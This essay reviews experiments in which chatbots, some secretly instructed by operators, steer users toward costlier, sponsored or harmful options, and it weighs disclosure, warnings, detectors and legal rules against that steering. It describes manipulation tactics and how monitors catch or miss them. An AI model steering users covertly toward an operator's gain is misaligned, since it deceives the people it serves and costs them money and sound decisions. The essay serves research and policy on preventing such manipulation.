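In a laboratory experiment by Zac and Gal, 265 people had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and kept whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary online search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. People with a chatbot spent more than people who used search, but the products they bought had no better customer ratings. The increase in spending was largest with the steering version, at over €1.

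The extra spending may not have been a pure loss, because ratings are a crude measure of quality and a buyer may have liked a more expensive T-shirt more for reasons that ratings don't capture. The ordinary chatbots also raised spending, without being instructed to. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the models' tendency to recommend established brands, which tend to charge more, whereas Amazon's own search favours bestsellers. The brands benefit from this even if they haven't paid anyone.

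The shoppers who used chatbots reported less trust and found the task harder than people who used search, so trust in the chatbots does not explain why they spent more. People can still buy from an advisor's short list when they distrust the advisor.

### Chatbots with a hidden goal

In the fund and e-book experiments, the researchers told the model which option to promote but gave it no list of psychological tricks. Such a list may add little. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss decisions with one of three versions of GPT-4o. One version was meant to help. Another had a hidden goal and a scoring rule that gave it 100 points if the user came to prefer a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of manipulation tactics from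 the psychological literature.

Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker, for an imaginary customer with a budget. The best option met the customer's needs, while the harmful ones were a probable scam, a product over budget and a cheap one with costly subscription fees. After the conversation, about 60% of decisions shifted to a harmful option with either manipulative version of the chatbot, compared with about a third with the helpful version. (The latter figure is 35.8% in the paper's abstract and 28.3% in its results.) The catalogue of tactics made no significant difference to these shifts. It may have made the manipulation easier to spot, since 29% of participants who used the version with the catalogue mentioned signs of a hidden motive, compared with 13% for the version without it.

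The comparison is weaker than in the fund experiment because every participant used a chatbot and the purchases were hypothetical. Surprisingly many people also switched to a harmful option after talking to a chatbot meant to help them, which suggests that many preferences in this task were already unstable.

Other participants in the same study discussed emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. With the manipulative versions of the chatbot, 42% of decisions shifted to a harmful way of coping, compared with 13% with the helpful version. Nobody stood to gain from these choices, so they didn't serve the advisor's interest, but they suggest that the influence extends beyond shopping.

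### Why disclosing the interest did so little

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy for dealing with conflicts of interest includes disclosure. Yet investors followed the bank's chatbot as much as the neutral one, and labels and a warning reduced how often people chose sponsored books by only 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

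The bank's disclosure and the labels may still have helped a little. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the disclosure could have kept up to about 9 in 100 investors from choosing it, given the uncertainty in the data. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that the labels could have reduced the chatbot's influence by up to about 12 points. Even effects of this size would leave most of the influence in place.

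The two failures probably have different causes. The investors got a vague disclosure that their bank might gain from their choice. They could guess that it gained from the fund its chatbot recommended, but in the experiment that fund was the better one about half the time. The sensible response would have been to ignore the recommendation and compare the fees, but people who can't do that have no other basis for choosing.

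Some investors may also have followed the advice out of kindness. The investors knew that another participant's bonus depended on their choice, and picking the wrong fund cost them only a few pence. If so, their choices would have hidden any suspicion that the disclosure aroused in others.

The e-book readers, by contrast, could see which books had sponsors. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people took in the label as a fact about the book without applying it to what the chatbot was telling them. The label also marked only the book that the chatbot praised, not its lukewarm descriptions of the others, which were more closely linked to the outcome. The researchers had also asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere, so they had no other source.

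AIhub describes an experiment with 179 people. Half of those whose chatbot labelled its sponsored suggestions said they hadn't noticed any advertising. Many users preferred the replies with ads, although the ads made the chatbot 3–4% worse at many tasks.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make human advisors' advice worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), a review of research on disclosure, advisors estimated what a jar was worth, and their clients earned more the closer their own guess came to the true value. Cain and colleagues found that clients discounted biased advice too little, even after learning of the conflict of interest, and that advisors exaggerated more once they had disclosed it.

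Disclosing an advisor's conflict of interest can hurt the client, as an invented example shows. Suppose a jar holds €10, and an advisor who gains from high guesses tells the client it holds €12. Without disclosure, the client trusts the advisor, guesses €12 and is €2 off. With disclosure, the advisor says €15, and the client subtracts €2 and guesses €13, which is €3 off.

Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the exaggeration. Advisors expect clients to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate, as in the cheap-talk model. They also feel morally free to push harder because they have given fair warning. The same three researchers examined both mechanisms further in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

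Nothing similar appears to have happened with the chatbots. Salvi and colleagues found that the models used almost the same tactics with and without labels, except that they occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. But the researchers gave the models the same instruction to persuade in both cases. A shop that lost sales after a labelling rule took effect could tell its chatbot to push harder, and the exaggeration would then come from the operator rather than the advisor.

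Disclosure can also work by shaming advisors into behaving better, even if clients become no warier. The evidence for this is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reports that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several types of drugs, branded and generic, while a 2012 federal law on drug companies' payments to doctors had little effect on the average payment.

### Warnings that worked

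Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that laboratory studies of disclosure disagree in part because disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the advisor is deliberately lying. The chatbot tests in which warnings worked partly fit this explanation, because the warnings were about manipulation rather than money.

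The simplest intervention was a short notice before a political conversation. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a model instructed to change their views. Some first read that chatbots can have "motives beyond just providing accurate information" and that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate. Opinions moved about 8 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's side without the notice, and the notice reduced that shift by 48% (with a margin of error of 11 percentage points either way). It did not significantly reduce general trust in generative AI.

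In one of the two experiments, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no significant difference. It therefore seems unlikely that telling the fund investors which fund earned the bonus would have made them resist the bank's chatbot, although political opinions and funds may differ in this respect.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings given during a conversation. In the study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money, and the chatbot secretly promoted a harmful view. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the interface tagged each manipulative reply, and users could click to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden motive. The beliefs of DISARM users moved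 3.3 points out of 100 toward the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people without the interface.

This is the largest protective effect in any of these experiments, but the interface could read the chatbot's plan, in which the model recorded the tactic it was about to use. No real product would have that advantage. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately with each other, and an AI classifier's labels barely matched theirs. People who have seen repeated notices of manipulation may also be reluctant to report that it worked on them.

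*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) measured hypothetical choices rather than opinions, which both earlier experiments measured. Its 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation with a chatbot that tried to manipulate them at ten fixed points. At one of these, the chatbot called a hotel "a boutique gem" and described a rival in a single plain sentence. The promoted hotel cost more and had worse reviews, making it close to a dominated option.

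For some participants, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked when a separate AI model detected manipulation, and a message appeared suggesting that they think again. They could dismiss the warning with a click. These participants followed 54% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 72% for those without the dog. Four of the 30 people with the dog chose the worse hotel, compared with 15 of the 30 without it. Because the groups were small, the true difference in hotel choices is uncertain, but it is probably between about 15 and nearly 60 percentage points.

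Making people write a reply before continuing did not help. They followed 63% of the suggestions, not significantly different from either of the other groups. Briefing people in advance lowered the figure to about 60%, but the reduction fell just short of statistical significance. Participants could also flag suspicious messages, and the barking dog didn't make them do so more often. A warning can apparently change a decision even if the user doesn't become good at recognising manipulation.

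Poonsiriwong and colleagues had more success with automatic detection than Smith and colleagues did, probably because Poonsiriwong's team had scripted the manipulation to be fairly blatant. Their detector matched the script about 80% of the time, and most of its mistakes were false alarms. Zac and Gal report that a neutral language model could detect manipulative wording in shopping conversations with moderate accuracy. Manipulation would be harder to detect if a shop instructed its chatbot to be subtle.

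### Something to fall back on

Cain and Banker's argument can't be the whole explanation. Participants in the bookshop also learned that the chatbot would promote certain books, and this helped them little. People also differed in what they could rely on once they had a reason for doubt. In the political conversations and with DISARM, they already had their own opinion before the chat. The travellers had links to the hotels' prices and reviews. The e-book readers had only the chatbot's descriptions, and many investors couldn't work out the fees.

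The failure of warnings about flattery also fits this pattern. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend can fall back on their own opinion too, but the chatbot has been flattering that opinion. No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Researchers could do so by repeating the fund experiment with a warning and giving half of the investors a simple fee calculator.

None of the three successful tests checked whether people with a warning still followed good advice, so part of the benefit may come from indiscriminate distrust. The fund experiment shows what that could cost. If a share q of chatbots promote the worse fund and the rest promote the better one, the percentage of users who choose well is

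87.2 − 52.8q

This falls below the 63.7% for unadvised investors only when q, the share of chatbots steering people wrong, exceeds about 0.45. Below that threshold, a warning that made everyone ignore chatbots would do more harm than good.

Better comparisons avoid this trade-off, and users may be able to get them from the chatbot itself. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues with twelve models. Adding a request for a table to the user's message, about thirty tokens (roughly a sentence or two), removed the bias toward sponsored products in every model. A table puts the prices side by side, which leaves less room for emphasis and omission. However, the study tested models rather than people, and a customer who doesn't suspect anything has no reason to ask for a table. Asking for one also didn't solve the problem of harmful sponsored products,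 which in the original tests were payday loans. A table can help a borrower find the cheapest payday lender, but it won't show that she might be better off without any of them.

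## When steering by an advisor is wrong, and the rules proposed against it

In the fund experiment, GPT-5 mini had the same instruction to "subtly steer" investors whether it was promoting the better fund or the worse one. If only the investors it steered to the worse fund have grounds for complaint, steering is wrong because of the loss it causes. If those it steered to the better fund also have grounds for complaint, something must be wrong with the method. Most philosophical accounts of manipulation focus on the method, but they differ on what is wrong with it.

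### Three accounts of manipulation

The best-known account, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's *Online Manipulation* (2019), treats manipulation as hidden influence and distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion. Someone who hears an argument can weigh it, and someone who receives a threat knows she is under pressure, but a manipulated person doesn't realise what is influencing her. Their companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), adds that the influence targets and exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. A shop's chatbot would be manipulative by this definition if it learned when a customer was tired and saved its most expensive suggestions for then.

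People can manipulate each other openly, which is a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden. A man who wants a lift to the airport may remind his sister of everything he has done for her. She sees what he is doing, feels guilty and drives him anyway. A defender of the view could reply that the influence is still hidden because she doesn't know how strongly guilt affects her. But people rarely know everything that influences them, so by that standard almost all influence would be hidden.

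Another account, close to the one in Google DeepMind's study of harmful manipulation, is that manipulation bypasses or subverts a person's reasoning. This explains the lift to the airport better, because the sister gives in to pressure rather than to a good reason for driving. However, many harmless influences, such as a friendly tone or soft music in a restaurant, also bypass reasoning.

Some manipulation even depends on the victim reasoning well. If a salesman tells a careful investor only the true facts that favour his fund, she can reason correctly from them and decide to buy, as he wants. If manipulation means subverting someone's reasoning, his selection of facts could count, but this account then needs a standard for fair selection, because every advisor has to select some facts.

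According to the carelessness account, someone manipulates another person if he wants a particular result and doesn't care whether his method helps her see reasons for it. He needn't hide anything or bypass her reasoning. The account suits AI advisors because the people who deploy a language model have intentions, even if it is unclear whether the model does. An operator who tries several prompts and keeps the most profitable one picks a method without caring whether it helps customers think.

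But this makes manipulation depend on the influencer's attitude rather than on what happens to the person being influenced. Suppose two banks send customers the same accurate comparison of funds, one to inform them and the other because tests showed that the comparison increases sales. Only the second bank would be manipulating its customers, even though both sets of customers read the same words and have equally good reasons for their choice.

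### Where the accounts disagree

The table applies the three accounts to four cases.

| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassed or subverted reasoning | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true hint, chosen because it profits the advisor | Manipulative if it exploits a weakness | Disputed | Manipulative |
| A fully disclosed promotion that still works | Not manipulative | Depends on how it works | Usually manipulative |
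| A silent nudge toward the user's own stated goal | Disputed | Manipulative | Depends on the designer |
| Advice that helps the user cheat someone else | Not in itself | Not in itself | Not in itself |

The fund experiment suggests how a hint could be true but self-interested. Small investors did better with fund A, but most chose B when they had no advice, probably because its percentage fee was lower. A bank that profits from B could therefore have its chatbot mention only that B takes the smaller percentage.

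The bank's hint is manipulation under the hidden-influence account, because the bank conceals its motive and exploits a common mistake. It is also manipulation under the carelessness account. It is harder to call it manipulation under the bypass account, because the customer got a true reason and reasoned from it. If she invests a larger amount, B is the better fund, and the same hint leads her to the right choice. The hint is still wrong under the carelessness account, though many people would see little to complain about.

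The e-book experiment comes close to a disclosed promotion that still works, since labels and a warning did little to reduce sales of sponsored books. But the chatbot didn't tell readers that it would describe the other books flatly, so part of the influence stayed hidden. If it had disclosed that too and sold just as many sponsored books, the promotion would have to count as acceptable under the hidden-influence account. It could still be wrong under the other two, at least if the chatbot still influenced readers without helping them think. The accounts differ most sharply here, because this case decides whether more honest labels could ever be enough.

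Suppose a user tells a savings app that she wants to put aside £100 a month. On payday, the app's chatbot nudges her by showing her a £100 transfer already filled in, because people tend to accept defaults. This bypasses her reasoning. Whether it counts as hidden influence depends on whether she notices and whether using someone's inertia for her own benefit can count as "exploiting" it. Under the carelessness account, the designers needed to care both about her savings and about whether she could see the reason for the transfer.

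The sentence "You said you wanted to save £100 a month" would largely remove the problem under all three accounts. The European Commission also gives weight to consent in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*. One of its examples is software that teaches languages with subliminal techniques, which work below conscious awareness. The Commission doesn't consider this manipulative if users know about the techniques and freely agree to them.

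None of the accounts explains what is wrong when a shop's chatbot tells a customer how to return worn clothes as new. The chatbot may answer her openly and accurately, and she gains from the answer. It harms the shop's owner and the next buyer, who never spoke to it. GPT-J's advice to lie is less clear, since telling people that a little dishonesty does no harm may exploit their wish for an excuse. But even if it manipulated them, the main objection is that it helped them take someone else's money. That objection requires an ordinary principle against helping people cheat, which observers who put some of the blame on an advisor seem to accept.

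### The argument for loyalty

An advisor can also wrong the user without manipulating her. A doctor who prescribes a drug because its manufacturer pays him has betrayed his patient, even if he admits why he prescribed it and describes the drug accurately. Doctors and trustees (people who manage property for someone else) owe a duty of loyalty, which means they must not base what they recommend or do on their own gain.

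The legal scholar Jack Balkin has argued that online companies owe their users similar duties, and calls such companies "information fiduciaries". Applied to AI advisors, the argument goes like this:

1. Doctors and trustees owe loyalty because people depend on their judgement, can't easily check it, and entrust them with private information or property.
2. People who ask an AI advisor for help are in a similar position.
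3. Companies encourage this dependence by presenting their chatbots as helpful assistants.
4. Weaker remedies, such as labels or switching to another chatbot, don't protect users well enough.
5. People in a similar position deserve similar protection.
6. Companies therefore must not let their own gain decide what their AI advisors recommend.

The duty would fall on the companies because a chatbot can't pay damages or lose a licence.

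Premise 2 is convincing for someone who describes her debts or symptoms to a chatbot, but not for someone who just needs to buy dog food. Premise 1 may leave something out, since car owners depend on mechanics and often can't check their work, yet mechanics owe them honesty and competent repairs rather than a trustee's loyalty. Perhaps an advisor owes loyalty only when the stakes are high or when it has power over someone's affairs. If so, an AI advisor that can spend the user's money has a stronger duty than one that only makes suggestions.

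The evidence for premise 4 is incomplete. Labels have performed poorly, but asking models for a table removed the bias toward sponsored products in their answers. If tables also help real customers, a rule requiring a fair comparison might do much of what loyalty is meant to do, at a lower cost to companies.

### Free services, company interests and other people

One reply is that users may accept advertising in return for a free service, as newspaper readers do. Forbidding this exchange could leave people who can't afford a subscription with a worse assistant or none. But an advisor can be loyal to users and still earn money. A company can show ads beside an answer without letting them affect it, as OpenAI says it does. The reply is a much weaker defence of advice that advertisers can influence, because the user can't see what she is giving up in exchange for the free service.

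Greubel and colleagues point out that even a small difference in annual fees adds up over 30 years or more. For example, £10,000 that grows by 5% a year becomes about £43,200 in 30 years. If a chatbot steers a saver into an otherwise identical fund that charges an extra half a percentage point a year, she ends up with about £37,500, which is £5,700 less. Even if she agreed to "ads", it is hard to argue that she agreed to that loss.

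Companies also have legitimate interests. People don't expect a bookseller to send customers to a cheaper shop across the road, and a shop's chatbot may reasonably recommend only what the shop sells. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen raised a more general problem with Balkin's proposal. They argued that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, which can conflict with loyalty to users. A law could put users first, but a company that depends on advertising would then constantly be working against its own business model.

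These points support a duty that varies with the chatbot's role. A customer who opens a bookshop's chatbot knows roughly whose interests it serves, while someone who asks a general assistant for a book has less reason to expect a sales pitch. A travel site's chatbot called "your personal travel advisor" falls in between, and the name gives customers a reason to expect more than a salesperson's honesty. Even a shop's interest in selling its own stock doesn't justify steering a customer to the worse of two products it sells.

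Loyalty also protects only the user, and could make things worse for everyone else. A perfectly loyal advisor would explain how to return the worn clothes or recommend reporting a six. Lawyers owe their clients loyalty but may not help them commit fraud, and an AI advisor would need similar limits. Most of the argument for loyalty would still hold with those limits, because it never implied that users are entitled to help with cheating.

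Loyalty is harder to define when the user's wishes and interests differ. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend may want flattery, and a chatbot that provides it is arguably doing what she asked. If loyalty means serving her longer-term interests, the company has to decide what those are. The savings app avoids this problem only because the user stated her goal in advance.

### What the law covers now

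Neither the EU nor the United States has a general duty of loyalty for AI advisors. Several laws cover parts of the problem.

| Rule | Hidden techniques | Source disclosure | Interest disclosure | Quality of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Banned if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm | Not required | Not required | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Not covered | Required unless obvious | Agents should name whom they act for | Not covered |
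| EU law on unfair commercial practices | Banned if misleading or aggressive | No specific rule | Required for paid search rankings, among other things | Covers misleading claims |
| EU investment law (MiFID II) | Covered indirectly | No specific rule | Required for conflicts the firm can't prevent | Must suit the client |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | Banned if deceptive or unfair | Only if silence would deceive | Only if silence would deceive | Covers deceptive claims |
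| US investment law | Covered indirectly | No specific rule | Required | Must be in the client's best interest |

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned selling, deploying or using AI systems that employ subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques under certain conditions. The techniques must aim to distort someone's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead that person to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

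The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left this ban unchanged. It added bans, starting on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The ban covers more than the hidden-influence account does. *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, extends it to techniques that people notice but can't resist, which might include an AI version of the guilt trip. Nobody has to intend harm, and the European Commission says an AI system can fall under the ban after picking up manipulative techniques in training. But the Commission exempts incidental manipulation if the developer took appropriate precautions, which is close to asking whether the developer was careless.

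Most of the steering in the experiments would probably fall outside the ban because it caused too little harm. Choosing the worse fund, for example, cost each investor only a few pence. (The experiment itself was exempt because the Act excludes systems built solely for scientific research.) The ban would be much more likely to cover a real chatbot that cost someone thousands of pounds of her pension.

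The ban is harder to apply when a system causes many people small losses. The Commission considers how many people a system harms, but it also wants the effect on each individual to be significant. If a bank's chatbot cost a million customers €5 each, the bank would gain €5 million, and the chatbot might still fall outside the ban.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make informed decisions, because these people may already be less able to protect themselves. It could apply to a chatbot that deliberately exploits people's desperation to sell them payday loans. It is less clear whether a model exploits anyone by merely mentioning a sponsored lender.

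Both bans cover harm to third parties. But a chatbot that gives a customer frank advice on cheating a shop wouldn't normally fall under Article 5, because it hasn't manipulated her or exploited a vulnerability. That would be a matter for the general law on fraud.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required developers to design AI systems that interact with people so that users learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with an AI. The duty doesn't apply where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and careful person. The 2026 amendments didn't change this duty. For systems already on the market, they gave developers until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty in Article 50(2), which is to mark AI-generated content in a form that computers can read.

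The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it interprets the duty. Calling a chatbot an "assistant" isn't enough, and neither is a line in the terms and conditions. One clear notice will usually do, but the Commission thinks chatbots giving financial, legal or health advice will probably need to repeat it. The duty covers humanoid robots too, although visible machinery can help make a notice unnecessary.

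One of the Commission's stated aims is to prevent overreliance. The GPT-J experiment gives little reason to expect that disclosing the source will do this, since people followed the AI's advice to lie just as much when they knew an AI had written it. Disclosure may still be worthwhile because people may want to know whether they are confiding in a machine, even if knowing doesn't change what they choose.

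The guidelines come closest to requiring disclosure of interests when they discuss AI agents, which can make bookings or purchases. The Commission says an agent must disclose the person on whose behalf it acts, so a seller negotiating with a customer's agent would know whom it represents. But the agent could truthfully tell the customer that it acts "on your behalf" even if its operator earns a commission on whatever it buys.

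### EU consumer and investment law

The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive may protect shoppers better than the AI Act, because it doesn't require significant harm. It bans misleading actions and omissions that are likely to change an average consumer's decision, whether or not an AI is involved. Since 2022 it has also banned search results that don't clearly disclose payments for a higher ranking. It's unclear how far this rule applies to a chatbot that recommends three products in conversation, but a shop would take a risk by assuming it doesn't.

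The Directive can also apply to true hints. As the European Commission notes, the EU's highest court has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. A chatbot could therefore break the law by mentioning only B's smaller percentage to someone who would do better with A, even if the hint is true.

The EU's MiFID II directive has the strictest rules for investments. Greubel and colleagues explain that a chatbot that recommends a particular fund based on a customer's circumstances is generally giving investment advice under the directive. The firm must then act in the customer's best interests, manage conflicts of interest, check that the fund suits her and consider whether an equivalent product would meet her needs. Using a chatbot doesn't reduce these duties. The firm may recommend from a limited range if it discloses the limit. But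 if the chatbot recommends only a bank or broker, not a specific fund, the rules on investment advice may not apply.

MiFID II also prohibits firms from giving their staff incentives to recommend one product when another would suit the client better. An operator can steer a chatbot's recommendations without incentives, by writing its preference into the prompt. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a comparable limit applies to programming an AI.

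### Consumer and investment law in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers, including by omission, about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Under longstanding Commission policy, a small harm to many people can count as substantial. The chatbot that costs a million customers a few euros each might therefore be easier to stop under American consumer law than under the EU's AI Act, although banks mostly answer to other regulators.

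The Act does not generally require a chatbot to identify itself. California law goes a little further and prohibits using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Neither law requires a company to recommend the best product, and an honest but poor recommendation of a hotel or an e-book is generally legal.

Investment advice has to meet a higher standard. The Investment Advisers Act makes advisers fiduciaries, who owe their clients care and loyalty. But an adviser can often keep a conflict of interest by disclosing it fully and getting the client's informed consent. An operator that copied this model for chatbots would still rely on users to understand the disclosure.

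A separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, covers brokers who recommend investments to ordinary customers. According to Greubel and colleagues, a firm can't satisfy it through disclosure alone and must consider costs and reasonably available alternatives. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has said that recommending the more expensive of two otherwise equal products isn't in the customer's best interest. The choice between the two funds is almost exactly this case, so a real broker whose chatbot promoted the worse fund would have a hard time defending the recommendation.

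### Screening out the worst advice

Greubel and colleagues also propose that before an AI advisor recommends a product, the firm check whether an equivalent one leaves the customer at least as well off in every case and better off in some. If one does, the firm couldn't recommend the worse product unless it documented something about the customer that reverses the ranking. It would also keep a record of its recommendations and the alternatives it considered, for others to check. This rule doesn't depend on detecting manipulation or on users heeding a warning.

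The screen would have stopped the chatbot in the fund experiment from promoting the worse fund, provided it knew how much the customer was investing, while still letting it promote the better one. The screen would also be compatible with a shop's or bank's legitimate interests, because the firm could still favour its own products whenever they weren't clearly worse than another available option.

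As a backup, the researchers suggest that unusually low customer satisfaction could trigger an audit. Investors rated the neutral chatbot 4.08 out of 5 when it promoted the better fund and 3.75 when it promoted the worse one. A firm might detect this difference across thousands of customers, but most people were still fairly happy with bad advice, so a firm that waited for complaints would miss much of the harm.

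The screen works only for products that are easy to compare. It can't rank two novels, or two flights when the one that costs twice as much leaves at a better time. Like a comparison table, it also can't show whether a borrower should take out a payday loan at all. For such decisions, someone still has to judge what is good for the user, as a duty of loyalty would require.
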